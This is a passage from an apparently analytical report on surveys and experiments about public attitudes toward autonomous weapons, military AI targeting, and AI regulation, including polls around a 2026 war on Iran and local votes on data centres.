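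DiGiuseppe and colleagues interpret their findings as a sign that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon. That fits the effect of rivals developing such weapons, but an ally's drones don't threaten Americans. When Americans hear that Britain or Japan is building a weapon, they may instead conclude that it works and that respectable countries consider it acceptable. If so, some of the apparent fear of falling behind is a willingness to follow others. To separate the two, researchers could tell some respondents that rivals had tried the weapons and abandoned them as useless, and others that allies had adopted them despite facing no particular threat.

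Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their country to have autonomous weapons and also want a treaty against them. A voter may think that her country should give them up if every other country does, but should not be the only one without them. People's answers about whether their country should develop these weapons are therefore a poor guide to their opinion on a ban.

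### Mistakes that kill civilians

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, tested three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be held responsible when they do, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone whose target is selected by a human pilot or one whose target is selected by a computer program. Both keep the UN troops out of danger, and both might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants said which drone the commander should use.

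The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the story. The control version gave no figures on the risk of a mistake. Three others cited data from previous operations indicating that the risk was equal for both drones, somewhat higher for the piloted one, or much higher for the piloted one. The fifth combined equal risk with a statement about accountable officers.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report most of their results as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. In the control group, 7 percent chose the autonomous drone, so the odds were 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. The odds in the equal-risk group were 2.01 times as high, or about 0.151, which is a share of 0.151 / 1.151, or 13 percent. The other shares in this table come from the same calculation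 and are approximate.

| Risk of hitting civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | *p* | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figures | – | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.01 | 0.034 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.24 | below 0.001 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.24 | 0.308 | about 66% |

People are averse to autonomous weapons partly because they believe machines make more mistakes. The researchers gave the control version to another 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risks. The average guess was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. People who read that the risks were equal were more willing to use the autonomous drone, presumably because the figures corrected this belief.

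Even at equal risk, about 87 percent chose the human pilot. Respondents had to pick one drone, so this figure could include people with only a slight preference for human judgement. In the next version, keeping the pilot meant a somewhat greater danger to villagers, and support for the autonomous drone rose by almost 50 points. Many Americans seem to prefer a human decision, but not enough to accept greater danger to civilians for it.

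About a third still preferred the piloted drone when it was much more likely to hit civilians. Some may believe that a machine should never choose whom to kill. Others may have distrusted the figures, or expected that a program with a good record would fail in an unfamiliar village. Only the second group would change their minds if they came to trust the evidence.

Supporters in Carpenter's survey rarely mentioned civilian deaths. Americans do not seem to think of autonomous weapons as a way to spare foreign civilians, but they respond strongly when someone presents the weapons that way. This gives governments and manufacturers a good reason to do so, whether or not the weapons are more accurate.

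A later experiment, *Mind over Metal* by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the risk of misidentified targets. It also varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, because earlier studies often used a terrorist group, which may have raised approval. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. The risk of error therefore matters to people outside the United States too, and in conflicts with states as well as terrorist groups.

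Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, support for autonomous weapons was also higher in China than in the United States (32 percent against 24), but so was opposition (60 percent against 52). Both could be higher because only 8 percent of Chinese respondents took neither side, compared with 24 percent of Americans. Reporting only the opposition figures would hide the higher support in China.

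### Blame and human dignity

It is less clear who is to blame for a program's mistake than for a pilot's, a problem philosophers and lawyers call a responsibility gap. In another survey by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a piloted one, and 55 percent said the same of moral responsibility.

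Yet accountability had little influence on which drone people chose. In the main experiment, one group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing. They were not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. The two groups had 391 members in total, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of less than about 7 percentage points. Participants may also have doubted the promise, since armies often say that someone will be held accountable.

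*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on blame and trust with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how much control a human or a machine had. As the machine's autonomy increased, people blamed the drone operator less for a mistake that killed civilians. They also had less interpersonal trust, the trust one person has in another, but their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

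The result on reliability seems to conflict with the guesses of 55 and 37 percent in the Nigerian scenario. This may be because those participants estimated the risks of both drones side by side, which prompted them to look for a difference. News reports usually describe one system at a time, so in everyday life people may worry less about a machine's mistakes than they do in a study that compares it with a human.

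*Algorithmic Aversion* and the experiments by Zwald and colleagues together suggest that armed forces could face less public anger over civilian deaths as they automate. This could happen if people blame operators less when machines decide, but do not reject the machines for that reason. The blame might instead move to commanders, ministers or manufacturers.

People can apply the same moral rule to humans and machines and still assign blame differently. *AI in the Sky*, an older set of three studies, described a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. An AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot had to decide whether to go ahead. More than 80 percent of participants said the strike should go ahead, regardless of which was deciding, but their patterns of blame differed. These figures exclude participants who were uncomfortable making moral judgements about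 a machine, so they may leave out people who found the whole idea objectionable. Only 51 percent were comfortable judging the autonomous drone, compared with 72 percent for the AI.

The argument from dignity is that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so it treats its victim as a data point. To test whether this matters to the public, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recontacted their 999 participants a month later, and 836 replied. The respondents rated how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignified treatment, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that an automated execution device would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Those who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.

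The link between believing that only humans should kill humans and opposing autonomous weapons is weak evidence for the dignity argument, because the two views are almost the same. The belief would predict the opposition even if nobody cared about dignity. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between death by piloted drone and death by autonomous drone. Far more people had a simpler moral objection, with 41 percent considering killing by a computer program less ethical. Some participants in the control group wrote that a human pilot has compassion or can decide not to fire. Those comments are about what the attacker might do, while the dignity argument is about the victim's standing.

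### Moral objections and practical ones

In surveys, opponents of autonomous weapons seem to object most often on moral grounds. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite polling in which 66 percent of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, 53 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 percent worried about malfunctions. In the experiments, though, information about mistakes changed far more answers than anything else the researchers tried.

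*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It separates two questions that people often confuse, whether an attitude comes from moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent nature or its effects. Together, the answers give four kinds of reasoning. An earlier working paper with the same title (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) named four types of reaction, which roughly fit these categories as follows. The example objections are invented.

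| | About the weapon itself | About its effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral instinct: "A machine must never decide to kill." | Moral outcome: "It will kill too many civilians." |
| **No moral conviction** | Technology sceptic: "I don't trust computers with anything important." | Operational outcome: "It will fail in combat." |

Horowitz and Maxey tested the framework in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American academic survey. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had various reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

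Moral objections are therefore not always fixed. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they will kill children has a moral reason, but the same reason should lead her to support them if the human-piloted alternative kills more. Many participants who chose the safer drone in the Nigerian scenario may have been following their consciences. This weakens one of Carpenter's arguments, since a person who changes her mind after learning new information has not necessarily put morality aside. It also weakens the opposite argument, which says that opinions have no moral basis if they change with the facts. Carpenter and Horowitz would each need to know which facts changed people's minds, because a promise to save villagers appeals to conscience in a way that a promise to win faster does not.

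If autonomous weapons were taboo, people would reject them even when they knew that an alternative would do the same damage. People do react this way to some other weapons. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,046 Americans, surveyed in January 2023. Conjoint experiments show people options that differ at random in several features at once, and estimate the effect of each feature. In the scenario, the United States is considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. Participants saw ten pairs of possible strikes and rated their approval of each strike from 1 to 5.

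| Feature of the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
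| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

A conventional strike on a Russian factory with "some" deaths and a 65 percent chance of success had an expected rating of 2.84. A massive number of deaths lowers that rating by 0.57, to 2.27. With only "some" deaths, using a nuclear weapon instead lowers it by 0.91, and a 95 percent chance of success adds 0.18, for a rating of 2.11. On average, Americans would prefer a conventional strike to a nuclear one, even if the conventional strike killed many more people and was less likely to destroy the factory.

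Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence on support, but in these ratings the word "nuclear" lowered approval more than the worst death toll did. Taboo may not fully explain the effect, because "some" deaths is a vague description. Participants might reasonably suspect that a nuclear weapon causing "some" deaths would kill more people than a conventional bomb causing "some" deaths, or think of cancers that appear years later.

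The six weapon types in the conjoint experiment did not include autonomous weapons, so the results don't show where they would rank. The nearest substitute is the equal-risk version of the Nigerian scenario, in which most people preferred the human pilot. But a majority accepted the autonomous drone once it was somewhat safer for civilians. By contrast, 76 percent of people in the conjoint experiment chose a non-nuclear strike with moderate odds of success over a nuclear strike with high odds. The comparison is rough because people in one study weighed the weapon against the odds of success, while those in the other weighed it against civilian lives, which Americans value more. A fair test would add an autonomous drone to the weapons in the conjoint experiment.

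### The war on Iran

The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, gave people a real case of AI-assisted targeting. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This averages one target every 86 seconds, although many officers would have been working in parallel.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its causes are disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had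 in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

A news search found no poll that asked whether the strike or the use of AI in Iran had changed people's views of military AI, though one may exist. Other polls asked about the war itself. *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that most Americans in a July AP-NORC survey thought the war had not been worth fighting. According to The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war*, approval had been below 40 percent since the first strikes. Neither result shows what people think of military AI, because a person can oppose the war for its cost or aims and have no opinion on how officers found their targets.

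Two polls on military AI, one from before the war began and one from after, cannot measure the war's effect on opinion. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) dates from February 25, when 79 percent of respondents already wanted a human always to make the final decision to use lethal force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026) covers March 6 to 8 and comes from an advocacy group, so differences between the two polls could reflect their sponsors and questions. Demand for human control was also so high beforehand that a disaster had limited room to increase it.

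The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues could serve as a baseline because it began in January, before the war. If they asked new samples of people in the same countries the same questions, they could see whether support for military AI had changed, but not whether Minab or something else caused the change.

Based on the experiments, news that software had mistaken a school for a military target should reduce support, because beliefs about error had a large effect in the Nigerian scenario. News that humans had given the system old intelligence might not reduce support, or might even make human judgement look like the weak point. While the causes are in dispute, people can choose the explanation that suits their existing view of AI or of the war.

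This prediction is uncertain for several reasons. Maven helps people choose targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon if a human approves each strike. Participants in experiments read an exact risk and take it as true for the sake of the story, while the public in a war gets conflicting claims from governments and companies. A story about "civilians" also leaves out almost all the details in a news report on a bombed school.

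*Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) gives some reason to think that details about the targets affect support for a strike. In two earlier studies of US drone strikes, Lushenko and co-authors told some respondents the targets' skin colour, location, sex or gender role. Support was highest among respondents who read none of these details. They have since run an experiment in the United States and Israel on whether words or images that dehumanise a target affect support, and whether it matters that a machine makes the decision. If knowing more about the people under attack lowers support, surveys with anonymous victims will overestimate what the public would accept in a war where it sees photographs of the victims.

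### Which objections hold

Fear of error is the easiest to overcome. It explains part of the initial aversion to autonomous weapons, and evidence that a machine makes fewer mistakes overcame that aversion for about half of the participants in the Nigerian scenario. Fear of rivals increases acceptance by making the weapons seem necessary, and in the Gallup survey it reduced opposition by a third. Worries about accountability are common but had no measurable influence on the choice between drones. They may matter more when people decide what rules an army should follow than when they choose between two ways of carrying out a strike.

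Of the reasons people reject autonomous weapons, the conviction that only a human should decide to kill is the most likely to hold regardless of circumstances, though only for a minority. About a third of Americans opposed the weapons when other countries had them first, and about a third refused the autonomous drone when it was much safer for civilians. The two studies used different people and offered different reasons to accept the weapons, so they don't show how many people would refuse in both situations. That share could be well below a third, because someone who would reject the weapons in an arms race might accept them to save civilians.

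Researchers could measure how much people value human control by asking them to choose repeatedly between a drone with a human pilot and an autonomous one. The two drones would start out equally accurate. Researchers would then raise the number of civilians the pilot was expected to kill by mistake to one more than the machine, then five more, then fifty more. Most people would switch to the machine at some point, and that point would show how many extra deaths they would accept to keep a human in control. Anyone who believed the figures but still chose the pilot every time would be objecting to the machine itself.

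## From public fear to policy

Governments set the rules under which armed forces buy and use weapons. Someone who prefers human pilots to autonomous drones influences those rules only if she wants the government to act and officials then do what people like her want. Either condition can fail even when people fear AI. A driver who fears losing his job to software may doubt that any law would save it, and a minister may know what voters want and still do something else.

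### Support for use and support for regulation

Support for regulating AI extends beyond people who dislike it. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. Respondents rated on five-point scales whether AI should be used, whether it needed careful management, and whether the government should regulate it. They answered for AI in general and for three uses from a list of six that included medical diagnosis, driverless cars and autonomous weapons.

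The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which fits several regression equations at once. In this model, a trait can affect support both directly and indirectly, by changing how much benefit a person sees in AI. The traits included age, income, politics and four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism, which is discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it.

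People who saw more benefit in AI were much more supportive of its use, but perceived benefit had far less influence on whether they wanted it managed or regulated. The table shows the share of the differences between respondents that the full model explained, and the share explained by a version in which the four values had no influence on the answers.

| Opinion | Full model | Without the four values |
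|---|---|---|
| AI should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Removing the values from the model barely reduced its ability to predict support for using AI, because the model still included perceived benefit. But it more than halved the model's ability to predict support for managing and regulating AI. Whether people want AI regulated therefore seems to depend more on their values than on what they expect to gain from it.

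City dwellers, high earners and people in analytical jobs were more supportive of using AI and more likely to want it managed and regulated. Older and more conservative respondents were warier of AI but less supportive of government regulation. Some of them may distrust federal agencies even more than they distrust AI.

The study is limited as evidence about fear because it did not measure fear of AI. Its closest measure, techno-scepticism, combines worry about where technology is leading with cynicism about profits. The researchers also assumed that perceived benefit affects support, rather than the reverse, and they collected the answers before ChatGPT was released.

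More recent figures also suggest that people can like AI and want rules for it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91 percent of respondents said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, while 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. These two groups must overlap by at least 25 percentage points (91 + 34 − 100), so at least roughly three-quarters of the optimists wanted guardrails. By the same arithmetic, at least 16 points of the 25 percent who were not concerned about human survival, or nearly two-thirds of that group, wanted guardrails too.

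Given these results, companies and governments that promote AI's benefits, as the German research on risk and benefit recommends, may make people more willing to use AI without reducing their support for regulation.

### Standards, slowing down and stopping

Hardly anyone objects to "guardrails", because the word does not commit them to anything. Quinnipiac also asked about a specific rule, and 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent opposed it.

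Many respondents may have welcomed a delay rather than seen it as a drawback. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults conducted the same month, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. A harder test would include a drawback respondents would mind, such as higher prices or a longer wait for a new cancer drug.

Quinnipiac then gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23 percent picked one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News also concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

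Support for stopping AI development looks much higher when people judge it on its own. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, reports that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people evidently supported both. Someone who would be satisfied with slower development may still say yes to a pause, but would choose "slow down" from a list that includes it. Opinion may also have changed in the year between the two surveys.

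Competition with China does not seem to weaken these demands much. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may have favored the first option, since few people would choose the opposite of "careful". By contrast, information about rivals clearly affected support for autonomous weapons, perhaps because a weapon is an obvious response to another weapon.

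A demand for regulation can come from different fears. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a truck driver in Minnesota who pictures self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. Independent safety standards would not protect his job, and if the trucks passed every test, he would probably lose it sooner.

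People also have little faith in those who would regulate AI. In March, 74 percent of respondents in another Quinnipiac University Poll thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. Yet 63 percent of voters in a Fox News poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026). AP-NORC found that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. In September, 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in company leaders.

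This distrust may help explain why "independent" standards are so popular. In the 2021 survey, too, support for careful management was much broader than support for government regulation. However, someone, usually a government, has to appoint the independent body and give it the power to refuse a product.

### Limits on military AI

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly over how the armed forces could use the company's AI. YouGov reports that the Pentagon wanted to use AI tools for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration then tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court, according to *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust, new poll finds*.

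Several pollsters asked Americans about the dispute or the issues behind it, and their sponsors had different interests in the answers. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey that Morning Consult conducted on February 25. Technology companies help fund ITIF, and public support for letting companies set their own limits suits them. Morning Consult also conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for stronger rules on AI. Neither YouGov, which conducted its poll with *The Economist*, nor Quinnipiac University had an obvious stake in the result.

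| Poll | Companies may set limits | The government should prevail | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| ARI, March 6–8 | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| YouGov, March | 44% | 25% | 31% |

The questions differed. ARI asked what the government should do if a company refuses to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The 41 percent wanted the government to negotiate limits, while the 28 percent includes both people who would force the company to allow these uses and people who would ban it from doing business in the country. Even so, the share on the government's side varied by only four points, which suggests that the sponsors' interests did not distort this result much. The share on the companies' side varied more. Many of these opinions were probably weak, since 56 percent of respondents in the ITIF survey had heard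 little or nothing about the dispute.

In the YouGov poll, support for the companies' right to set limits varied more by party than by expectations of AI. Among people who expected AI to have negative effects on society, 52 percent supported that right, compared with 40 percent of those who expected positive effects. Support was 64 percent among Democrats and 24 percent among Republicans. Many respondents may have been judging the Trump administration as much as the technology.

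In the ITIF survey, 81 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, as did 79 percent of all adults. Most adults (71 percent) also thought the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons, even if it chose not to deploy them. At least half of the respondents must have held both views (79 + 71 − 100 = 50).

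These views are compatible because the survey question about research included two reasons to agree, understanding the technology and defending against enemies who might use it, and neither involves letting a machine kill. When people chose between policies, 49 percent wanted research without deployment, 21 percent wanted deployment and 13 percent wanted no research.

Some people supported both human control and deployment. Among Republicans, 35 percent wanted to develop and deploy the weapons, so at least 16 percent of them also wanted a human to make the final decision. They may picture an "AI-controlled" weapon that still waits for an officer's approval. Both a government that buys such weapons and a campaigner who wants a human to approve every strike could truthfully cite these answers as support.

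Wording affected ARI's results too. Seventy-two percent supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can use lethal force, and 13 percent opposed it. But when ARI asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29 percent agreed, more than twice the share that had opposed the requirement. Some of those who agreed probably had a rare emergency in mind, and some may tend to agree with survey questions.

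In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. In the nine-country survey of military AI, however, Americans leaned towards accepting AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes. The wording may explain much of the difference, since "select" suggests that the machine makes the choice, while "identify possible targets" suggests that someone else does.

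General concern about AI does not explain who opposes its military use. Quinnipiac found that 78 percent of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 onwards) and 82 percent of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964) were concerned about AI. Yet 58 percent of Generation Z opposed the military using AI in surveillance, compared with 36 percent of baby boomers. Generation Z also said they knew far more about AI, so ignorance is not a good explanation either. Their view of the armed forces, or of who might be watched, may matter more. In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, older and more conservative people were more supportive of using AI in weapons and to predict crime, despite their general wariness.

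### Whether officials follow public opinion

Researchers have tested whether public opinion influences officials by presenting them with hypothetical crises and invented poll results. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, studied military officers, who do not face voters but may still think that a democracy should fight only wars its people support. US officers' support for an operation in Somalia was 15 percentage points higher when they read that the public supported it than when they read that the public opposed it.

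In *Public opinion and decisions about military force in democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo found a similar difference of 16 points among members of the Israeli parliament who considered a strike in Lebanon. The members also feared political consequences if they went against the public. The researchers distinguish this responsiveness from selection, in which voters elect leaders who already share their views. Selection is unlikely to affect AI policy much while so few voters treat AI as a leading issue.

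Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because officials have strong strategic and moral reasons to ignore a poll. Between October 2024 and January 2025, political scientists recruited 103 British members of parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. Participants imagined advising their president or prime minister after Iran had killed thousands of people with chemical weapons. The leader could respond with nuclear missiles or conventional ones, which would cause less collateral damage but were less likely to destroy the remaining chemical weapons. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response to such an attack, and others read that 81 percent opposed it.

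| Likely to advise a nuclear strike | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The effect on members of parliament just missed statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. In another scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the poll made less difference, and its effect was significant only among the British government employees. Participants apparently gave more weight to strategy and less to public opinion once the enemy had broken the nuclear taboo.

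These experiments show that officials can be open to public opinion on the use of force, but the findings should be applied to AI with caution. The invented polls were lopsided and concerned exactly the decision at hand. A real official looking for public opinion on targeting software has to choose between a poll in which 51 percent oppose it and one in which 79 percent favor human control, and may misjudge opinion altogether. Participants also gave advice in an imaginary crisis and faced no consequences for it, and most of them do not make such decisions in their jobs.

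Adopting military AI also differs from ordering a nuclear strike, which is a single decision that the whole world learns about. Armed forces adopt AI through hundreds of contracts, software updates and changes in procedure, and voters hear about few of them. If a commander cut the time for checking each proposed target from two minutes to 20 seconds, the change could weaken human control more than a new weapon would, but no pollster would ask about it beforehand. Researchers could test whether public opinion affects such decisions by asking procurement officers to choose between two targeting systems, one slower and with more human review, and varying what the officers read about public opinion.

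Officials also influence public opinion. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews and found that Americans' opposition to a military intervention rose when they learned that senior officers opposed it. Officers' endorsement raised support, but by less. If generals said that autonomous weapons were necessary, they would be responsible for some of the public approval that followed. Sarah Maxey, who studies public support for war, sees leaders who misuse or bypass public consent as a bigger problem for American democracy than public opinion itself.

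A government's AI policy can differ greatly from public opinion, as it does in the US. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. That disapproval does him little political harm if people vote on other issues.

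### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In Europe, public fear of genetically modified (GM) crops led to legislation. The first large shipments of American GM soya arrived in 1996. That same year, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". GM crops had no scientific connection to BSE, but Europeans had just learned not to rely on what officials told them about food.

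Environmental groups campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops, newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods", and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union (EU) had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until May 2004. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the pause in approvals had caused undue delay, without deciding whether the crops were safe. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the growing of an approved crop on grounds such as land use or public policy, and more than half of them soon did.

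Fear was one of several causes. Restrictions also protected European farmers from American competitors, and Green parties had entered government in France, Italy and Germany. Fear had an effect partly because shoppers saw nothing to gain from GM soya, which mainly helped farmers control weeds, and they could easily buy something else. Supermarkets therefore lost little by dropping it. The EU's voting rules also helped opponents, because a minority of governments could block approvals.

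Europeans were more favourable to genetic engineering in medicine than in crops because they could see a benefit, and people with diabetes went on using insulin from modified bacteria. People also judge AI one use at a time. A general halt to AI would be harder to achieve than the halt on GM crops, because most American adults already use AI tools and many would miss them. AI that screens job applicants or proposes military targets gives the public less direct benefit, but consumers cannot stop it by refusing to buy it. Opponents would need a court, legislature or government with the power to block these uses.

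### Data centres, superintelligence and human control

American opponents of data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, have used local ballots to restrict their construction. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 such measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

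Unlike poll answers, these votes on data centres have consequences, but they are poor evidence of how many people fear AI. Local costs explain a good deal of the opposition, and someone worried about electricity bills would have the same reason to oppose an aluminium smelter. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers have fought such projects for years.

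In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of these, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The poll listed only these three reasons, so it cannot show how many opponents also disliked AI. The Annenberg surveys are better evidence that local effects matter, because they found that opposition to local data centres rose in 2026 without a matching rise in pessimism about AI.

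Party politics also played a part. Democrats won the races for governor and senator in Texas, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Democratic candidates there campaigned heavily on data centres. The new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state about $3.3 billion. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. That complaint is about public spending and could apply equally to a subsidised football stadium. The Democratic victories also cannot show how many votes the issue changed, because voters were choosing between candidates with views on many other issues, including an unpopular war.

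The 41 places were also not a random sample of the country, because local measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project or where officials expect a fight. To separate dislike of AI from dislike of large buildings, researchers could describe the same site to everyone, with the same power and water use, but tell a random half that it would train AI and the other half that it would store photographs and bank records. Any difference in opposition between the two halves would come from the mention of AI.

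The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is more closely connected to fear of losing control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, which is critical of the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 30 percent chose "stop", suggests that most Americans want less than this. In November, Casar said that a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

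Concern about extinction had grown among American liberals by September, so the bill's sponsors may have been responding to their voters. But voters also take cues from politicians, and the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time. The unorganised majority in the polls may have little influence on the bill if members of Congress hear from a few thousand organised constituents on each side.

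Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has taken up the more popular demand for human control. On November 30, 2026, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Polls had shown worry about AI rising in Britain after the September warnings, but ministers had heard the same warnings, so the timing does not show whether voters influenced him.

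Calling for human control is politically easy because almost nobody opposes it. Disagreement starts when a government has to specify which systems a person must be able to stop, how quickly, and who pays if a company cannot comply. In September, a parliamentary committee asked for a British bill on AI, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.
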